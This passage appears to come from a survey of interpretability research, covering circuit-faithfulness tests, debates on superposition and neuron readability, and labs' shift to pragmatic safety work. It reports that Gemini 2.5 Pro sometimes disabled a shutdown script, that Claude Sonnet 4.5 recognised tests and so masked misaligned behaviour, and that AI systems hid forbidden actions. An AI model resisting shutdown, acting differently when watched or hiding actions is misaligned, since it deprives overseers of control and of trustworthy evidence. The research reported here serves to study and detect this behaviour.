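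Sutter and colleagues trained flexible translations on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. They used the indirect-object task and an algorithm with a single intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. Interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent even in models with random weights. These models cannot do the task, so the problem goes beyond what the theorem covers. On the equality task, however, one of the three algorithms never did much better than chance, probably because the translation was still not flexible enough.

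The flexible translations also failed when the test sentences used names that were missing from the training sentences. This suggests that the translations had partly memorised the names, which researchers can check for by testing on new ones. The accuracy of rotations, by contrast, rose roughly as the 410-million-parameter model learned the task and came close to perfect only when training was complete. Sutter and colleagues take this as an informal reason to prefer rotations here, but admit that they cannot justify it formally. A rotation could miss something that a model stores in a more complicated form.

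In *Parasite Features*, a follow-up from November 2026, Sutter, Yao and colleagues show that simple translations are not entirely safe either. They looked for a rule that English does not have, in which male subjects take "is" and female subjects take "are". Suppose that one number in a model's activations, g, is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and that another, n, makes the model write "is" when n is negative and "are" when n is positive. For both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter", n is −1, so the model correctly writes "is".

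We can translate each activation into u = g and v = n − g. The sentence about the man then has u = −1 and v = 0. If we replace its u with the woman's value, 1, and translate back, n = v + u becomes 1 and the model writes "are". The swap makes gender appear to control the verb, but the translation created that connection. The researchers found translations with this kind of effect in Pythia-1B, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

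Their other example, from Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, is the plausible hypothesis that a model adding two-digit numbers keeps track of whether to carry a 1. No rotation had revealed such a variable in Llama-3.1-8B, but the slightly more flexible maps did, and swapping it changed the tens digit as the algorithm predicts. Yet when the researchers removed the two dimensions involved, accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1. The model seems to add almost as well without this "carry", though self-repair could be hiding a larger role.

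Even a genuine match between a network and an algorithm may not show where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under corresponding interventions is not enough to locate them. Researchers also have to assign each variable its own separate part of the network.

### Testing six published circuits

Most circuits in the literature have no complete algorithm to test in this way. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, instead tested for three properties of an ideal circuit: it preserves the model's behaviour, contains everything relevant to the task, and has no unnecessary parts. Each test starts from a null hypothesis, which the researchers keep unless the data contradict it.

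The test for preserved behaviour compared the circuit's score with the full model's on each prompt. If the two are equally good, each should score higher about half the time. The null hypothesis was that the circuit's chance of scoring higher is between 40 and 60 per cent.

The localization test removed the circuit and scored the rest of the model. If the circuit contained everything relevant, the remainder should do no better on prompts where the full model does well than on prompts where it does poorly. The null hypothesis was therefore that the remainder's scores are independent of the full model's.

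To test minimality, they had to decide how small an edge's effect must be for the edge to count as unnecessary. They added random paths to the circuit, assumed these paths were useless, and measured the effect of removing one of their edges. The null hypothesis was that an edge in the original circuit has a larger effect than 90 per cent of these added edges. A circuit failed if they rejected this hypothesis for any of its edges, after a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges tested.

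| Circuit | Where it comes from | Preserved behaviour | Localization | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list | compiled from a program | passed | passed | passed |
| Proportion of a symbol | compiled from a program | passed | passed | passed |
| Induction | small trained transformer | failed | passed | passed |
| Variable names in Python documentation | small trained transformer | failed | failed | passed |
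| Indirect objects | GPT-2 small | failed | failed | failed |
| Years later than a starting year | GPT-2 small | failed | failed | failed |

The two compiled circuits show that a circuit can pass all three tests. The tests are very strict, so the results for GPT-2 small are less damning than they look. The test of preserved behaviour measures how often the circuit outscores the model, but not by how much. A circuit that scored 0.01 lower than the model on every prompt would fail, while one with large errors in both directions could pass. Passing the first two tests is also weaker evidence than it appears, because it means only that the data did not show the circuit falling short of the ideal. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests would miss a real flaw.

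The two GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model. Removing any of the four circuits in trained models did more damage than removing the same number of random edges from the rest of the model. So these circuits contain important components, even though they do not match the ideal.

However, many edges in these circuits seem to be unnecessary. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges from the circuit for later years, and about a fifth from the circuit for indirect objects, with little effect on faithfulness. Every head had passed Wang and colleagues' own minimality test, but that test was more lenient and applied to whole heads, so the two results are compatible.

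When the researchers removed either GPT-2 circuit by replacing its activations with values from a corrupted prompt, the model's behaviour changed more than when they replaced the activations in the entire model. This did not happen when they used zeros instead. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

### Four problems and their remedies

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four problems that researchers often treat as one. The second example in the table refers to Nikankin and colleagues' findings about arithmetic, and the others come from the experiments and the invented network above.

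| Problem | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error: limited data or chance gives the wrong result | The dead salmon | Correct for multiple comparisons, repeat with other data and random seeds, and report the uncertainty |
| Poor fit: no explanation of the permitted kind is accurate | Explaining addition with attention heads alone, when MLPs produce the answer | Report the error that remains, and consider other kinds of explanation |
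| Non-identifiability: several explanations fit equally well | The two XOR circuits | Use more varied interventions or permit fewer explanations, and report all that survive |
| Mismatch: the measurement is of something other than the claim | Reading sentiment from activations and concluding that training taught the model to compute it | Compare with null models, and limit the claim to what the experiment measured |

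The distinction matters because fixing one problem may not fix another. Testing the XOR network on a million more inputs would make the researcher more certain that a and b are enough, but it would not reveal that c and d are enough too. The worse of two circuits can also score higher on faithfulness, as earlier experiments showed, and more data would not necessarily correct that.

The right remedy for non-identifiability depends on its cause. If the method is so flexible that it can fit almost anything, as with Sutter and colleagues' unrestricted translations, researchers should restrict it. If the network has redundant routes, they need interventions that distinguish them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a proof for a network with two identical routes, each sufficient for the answer. Researchers can't choose between the routes by preferring the simpler one, because both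 are equally simple, but setting one route to a value that the current input would not produce shows that both belong in the explanation. In a language model, nobody knows in advance which interventions will do this.

Null models are relatively easy to build. Researchers can randomise a single layer, rotate the activations at random, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained version of the model. Shuffling the labels shows how well the method can fit noise, and a partly trained model can show whether the supposed mechanism was there before the behaviour was. These controls are not meant to restrict exploratory work, where researchers are still looking for a hypothesis to test.

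Some researchers doubt that an explanation has to be unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. By this standard, a circuit is good enough if it helps people predict and control a model's behaviour. Makelov and colleagues argued that distributed alignment search can change a model's answer through normally dormant pathways. Wu and colleagues similarly replied that the resulting explanation might misdescribe the usual mechanism but was still useful for prediction and manipulation.

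This is a reasonable defence as long as the purpose is clear. Either circuit can be used to predict the XOR network's answers. But deleting a and b would not stop the network computing XOR, because it would still get every answer right. By contrast, a researcher can use the "carry" in Llama to change the tens digit, but would be wrong to conclude that the model normally adds that way.

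## The dispute over whether complete circuit descriptions are within reach

Each circuit that researchers have tested covers a single behaviour, and usually only part of it. Many in the field had hoped to describe everything a network computes, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. Between late 2025 and late 2026, two leading interpretability teams publicly moved away from that goal. Over the same period, other researchers argued that the field had misunderstood one of the main obstacles to reaching it.

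### Why two laboratories changed direction

On 1 December 2025, Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues published Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They announced that their team had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering and would work directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. Progress towards full descriptions had disappointed them, including their own, and they listed several reasons why the goal still looked far off:

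- Networks may store features in superposition, sometimes across several layers at once.
- Sparse dictionaries leave a significant reconstruction error, which shows no sign of going away.
- Self-repair makes it hard to get clean information from interventions.
- Models now write long chains of reasoning, hold conversations and use tools.
- Networks designed to be interpretable show no sign of becoming cheap enough for the most capable models.

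Long reasoning and tool use greatly increase how much a complete circuit description must explain. The indirect-object circuit accounts for the choice of one token, but a model repairing software may write thousands, each depending on the earlier ones and on the output of its tools.

The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them by how well they reconstructed activations from a few features. Looking back, they couldn't say what a lower but still substantial error meant for understanding a model. They learned more from tasks with a definite outcome. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't. Sparse autoencoders were still useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's representation of whether it knows facts about something.

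Their main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0 per cent because the model had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers took a direction associated with this recognition from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than this vector.

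The example is good evidence that researchers can do useful work without a circuit, but it doesn't show whether they could have found one. Google DeepMind's team acknowledges that a core difficulty in this kind of work is checking that the change in behaviour isn't a side effect of the intervention. This would be easier to check if researchers knew which components use the direction, and for what.

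The team still studies models' internals, investigates the causes of particular behaviours and uses tools that suggest unexpected hypotheses. It starts with the simplest method and measures success on what it calls proxy tasks, such as discovering a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model. It accepts any level of detail in an explanation that solves the problem. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The researchers read its written reasoning, guessed that conflicting instructions had confused it, and added to the prompt that shutdown took priority. The model then always complied. The researchers could test their hypothesis by changing the prompt, without knowing which heads or neurons were involved.

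Nanda and colleagues call complete reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and want people to judge it by results on tasks. They do not claim that it is useless or impossible. In 2025 the interviewer Robert Wiblin had summarised Nanda's view more bleakly, saying Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead.

Some readers objected to the emphasis on near-term results. In a comment published with *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one asks how Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories before inventing them. The team partly agrees and thinks some of the field should follow curiosity, though its members disagree about how much. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if studying a model's internals has to beat easier methods that ignore them, the work that survives will be whatever improved the score, even if it explained nothing.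 In the shutdown case, for example, the team stopped once the easier method worked.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey writes that the main aim of Anthropic's team had been to understand networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

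Much of Lindsey's argument is about urgency. People can monitor a model by reading what it writes, but this works less well as models do more of their reasoning silently. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. People investigating such incidents want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

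The team now works on detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. It still does some basic research on how models think and generalise, including work that describes them "at different levels of abstraction". The global workspace study is arguably an example. In Marr's terms, it made progress on what a model represents but left much of the implementation unknown.

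### Rereading the evidence for superposition

If superposition is common, looking at a single neuron reveals little, because the neuron may combine unrelated concepts. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire helped produce some of the early evidence for this view. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argued that he and others had misread that evidence.

The best-known evidence came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. One of its neurons responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah also found a circuit in which a car detector seemed to pass its signal to a group of dog detectors. They concluded that the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons, so that later neurons could recover it.

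To see what this explanation requires, suppose a car adds 1 to each of three neurons that normally respond to different breeds of dog. A later neuron could treat activity in all three as a sign of a car, since a single dog rarely belongs to three breeds. But if no later neuron responds to the combination, the network isn't using it to store anything. Cammarata now reports that nothing in InceptionV1 responds to the combination in the car-and-dog circuit. He attributes the connections to ordinary generalisation and composition, and knows of no other published circuit with the required structure.

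This removes an influential example but does not refute the hypothesis. Small networks do learn superposition when researchers train them to store more features than they have dimensions and each feature is rarely active. Researchers do not yet know how much superposition occurs in large models trained on real data.

In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were interpretable. Cammarata retrained the network with architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep networks learn, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In smaller versions, a neuron covered cars in general instead of one kind of car. If lack of space caused unrelated concepts to share neurons, the smallest versions should have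 had many more neurons that combined such concepts.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, however, found that in AlexNet, another early image network, explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand than explanations based on the directions in which the network's activations vary most. AlexNet may have architectural problems like those Cammarata describes, which would make the two results compatible, but researchers should not assume that every network has readable neurons.

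Superposition is also easily confused with polysemanticity, in which a neuron responds to several things. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways polysemanticity can occur without superposition. In the simplest, two neurons represent two features as the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the first neuron responds to both features. Yet there are no more features than neurons, and the two directions are perpendicular, so they don't interfere.

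Conversely, even if every MLP neuron in GPT-2 small had a single clear meaning, there could still be a good deal of interference in the residual stream, where attention heads get their information. The model has 36,864 MLP neurons, all of which write to a residual stream with only 768 dimensions, so their output vectors cannot all be perpendicular to one another.

### How often a neuron has "one main job"

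Cammarata makes similar claims about language models. Because a neuron's activation can be positive or negative in many of these models, he counts each sign separately and calls it a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues estimate that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and they do not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent.

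Earlier estimates were far lower. In 2023, Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a small one-layer model from 0 to 14 for interpretability, and the median neuron got 0. An OpenAI project started by Cammarata found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Better tools, different models and different criteria may all have contributed to the change.

No fixed rule defines "one main job". Cammarata says the share of neurons that have one depends on how strong an activation must be to count and on which topics are grouped together. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether this is one job or three is partly a matter of taste. The researchers' tool also made mistakes. It looked only at the text before a token, so it recorded some of the Titanic neuron's activations as unrelated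 when they anticipated the word "boat". From small samples that he examined more closely, considering only strong activations, Cammarata estimates that the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures is closer to 97 per cent. He included a single estimate partly because early readers wanted one, and warns against taking it as precise.

He explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually acquires related uses. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron in its final form might think its uses had nothing in common.

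Watching neurons develop during training is better evidence than inventing a connection afterwards. People are good at finding connections, and a loose definition of "related" could make almost any mixture look reasonable. Researchers could build a null model by splicing together examples from two randomly chosen neurons, mixing these with examples from real neurons, and measuring how often a judge who didn't know which was which found "one main job" in the artificial ones.

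### Testing descriptions of neurons

Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), relies less on judgements of this kind. It examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Most of the model's MLP neurons are divided into groups called experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each token.

The researchers set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each pass through the model. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9 per cent. So a description of only a neuron's strongest activations still covers most of the neuron's influence.

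They then grouped each neuron's strong activations into "modes" according to the circuits around it, that is, which earlier components had activated the neuron and how later ones used its output. For example, they describe a neuron for Colorado that has a rare mode for tornadoes. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the others, though some did have several unrelated roles. For circuit research, this criterion is more useful than whether the texts look similar, because it shows whether the neuron is doing the same thing each time.

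AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron they studied, and a separate model used the descriptions to make predictions.

| Test | Result | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tell whether the neuron will be active in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text | Random text may be easy to rule out |
| Simulate its strong activations token by token | Recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating it | Weak activations, and the remaining 27% |
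| Write text that activates it | Stronger activity than anything in 10 billion tokens of text | What the neuron does on ordinary text |

The simulation is the most demanding of these tests. Suppose removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.10, and the best possible reconstruction under the test's conditions would undo 0.08 of that. A description that let the judge undo 0.058 would score about 73 per cent. To score that well, the description has to specify when the neuron is active and how strongly, with errors small enough for the model to keep using the signal. In the 95 per cent test, a description as crude as "Colorado" might be enough, since few random passages mention Colorado. The test would be harder if the comparison used passages that mention Colorado but don't activate the neuron.

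testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the work but measures it against one of the field's original aims, which was to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A description that works on ordinary text may fail on the unusual prompts that matter most for this. The same essay points out that nobody outside the leading labs can tell whether the techniques would work on models whose architectures are secret.

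inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested whether other models are as sparse. Across 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, the study measured how many neurons a model has to keep on each token if its loss may rise by no more than the same 2.9 per cent. As dense models, which don't use a router, got larger, the share they had to keep fell. In Gemma 3, for instance, it fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the number of neurons rose.

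| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B parameters | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 121,000 and 170,000 |

Goodfire's figure also left out the shared expert, a group of neurons that is active on every token. Including these neurons raises the share of active neurons that Goodfire's method keeps from 7.8 to about 18 per cent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted similar tokens together. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model and warns that the result may not apply to it.

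These are good reasons not to generalise from one model, but the data do not support the full claim in the criticism's title. A model could need 286,000 neurons for a token and still have a clear description for each of those neurons. inneratom-ai says a test of the claim about 90 per cent of poles is still to come.

### What a neuron adds to the output

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked mainly at what each neuron contributes to the output rather than what makes it active. They used the Jacobian lens to see which words a neuron's fixed output vector promotes.

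In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, one neuron in layer 28 helps the model produce "John" both as the author of the fourth Gospel and in the name of a password-cracking program, John the Ripper. An automated description based on the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention John. Although the neuron responds to unrelated inputs, it adds the same word in both cases.

In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. This does not show that 99 per cent of neurons have a single meaning, because a neuron can be active for different reasons at different times. The lens may also miss a second concept that has no single-token name. This figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent estimate therefore measure different things, and neither confirms the other.

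Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This makes it easier to compare neurons many layers apart.

Factual recall was more complicated, because the researchers usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the knowledge was spread out but still interpretable. This weakens a common argument for dictionaries, that distributed knowledge can't be understood one neuron at a time. But it also means that no single neuron holds the fact, so finding one interpretable neuron would give only a small part of the explanation.

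In a second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), the same researchers tested neurons on practical tasks. Selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had added. These results suggest that the descriptions are accurate enough to be useful, and they meet the kind of standard Google DeepMind's team asks for.

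### What readable neurons would change

If neurons are good units for describing circuits, researchers can do without sparse dictionaries and the error terms they leave in attribution graphs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, and introduced a method for tracing circuits directly through neurons.

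Even with a list of well-described MLP neurons, researchers would still have to choose the behaviour, the contrasting prompts and the score. The list would also leave out attention heads, which performed most of the identified computation in the indirect-object circuit, so it would not explain why a head attended to "Mary" and not "John".

Researchers can also describe individual neurons without knowing how they work together. Nikankin and colleagues described most of the important arithmetic neurons in their models with simple rules, but researchers still disagree about whether those neurons form an ordered algorithm. The 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a token form about 41 billion possible pairs. Most of those pairs will not matter for any one answer, but finding the ones that do is the same search problem researchers started with.

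Researchers can read every parameter of a small model and still fail to explain it completely. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, January 2026) describes a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest network that the researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding another with 432 and failed. Those 432 parameters would fit on a single page, so access and scale cannot be the main difficulty. The researchers' standard for full understanding is high, and a model's size doesn't determine how hard it is to explain, but a network with 32 billion parameters is very unlikely to be easier to explain by the same standard.

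Hilton thinks the field has spent too much effort on partial explanations of very complicated models and too little on complete explanations of slightly complicated ones. Google DeepMind gives almost the opposite advice, since it considers toy models and GPT-2 small too far from current systems to be a good default. The two recommendations serve different goals. A partial explanation can be enough to fix a misleading safety test, but researchers can only learn whether complete explanations are possible by attempting them.

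Another problem is deciding where a circuit ends. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) began with the idea that circuits compete and survive during training, a little like organisms under natural selection, but came to think that this took the hardest part for granted, because nobody had specified what separates one circuit from another. The essay suggests, as an incomplete proposal, looking for parts that training preserves or removes together. This would provide a way to draw boundaries without starting from a task that a person has named.

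### Agents that propose and test explanations

Even a perfect set of units would be of limited use if a person had to study each neuron by hand. AI agents can now do much of this work. Google DeepMind's team counts investigations that agents can carry out among the field's real achievements, and Goodfire's neuron descriptions depended on agents.

Those agents formed their own hypotheses as well as testing them. They ran experiments on a neuron and wrote an explanation that another model could use to make predictions. The 95 and 73 per cent scores measure how well these hypotheses did. But people had already chosen the neuron as the unit, a short piece of text as the form of explanation, and the prediction of activations as the test of success. The agents had a smaller role in Shone and Dunlap's work, where a Claude agent helped to choose neurons for a given concept. The researchers also used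 a simple similarity search to do this.

Elie (2026), in *J-space, open models*, describes a looser collaboration from July 2026. Elie, who is not a specialist in interpretability, had some questions about the J-space and asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable to suggest others. The model then ran six experiments almost autonomously, on subjects such as when the structure forms during training and whether it transfers between models. Two were follow-ups to earlier results. Elie writes that he would never have had the time to run the experiments himself and would not have thought of some of the work, but that an expert might not find the designs sensible.

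This is a modest example of an AI system contributing hypotheses. Fable's suggestions started from Elie's questions and from a paper that took the idea of a workspace from neuroscience. Fable extended that idea to other models and conditions but did not replace it with a different account of what the models compute.

Faster testing also produces more false positives unless researchers correct for the number of tests, as the dead salmon study showed. Goodfire has a separate model predict a neuron's behaviour from the description alone, which is a partial safeguard if the test passages are new and include difficult cases. For a circuit, an agent would similarly commit to an algorithm and predict the results of interventions before running them.

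Describing a circuit is much harder for an agent than describing a neuron, because the agent has to explain how the circuit's many parts work together and say which rival algorithms its experiments would rule out. Hilton's 432-parameter network would be a good place to try this. People have worked hard on the network without fully explaining it, so an agent could not succeed by repeating a known answer.
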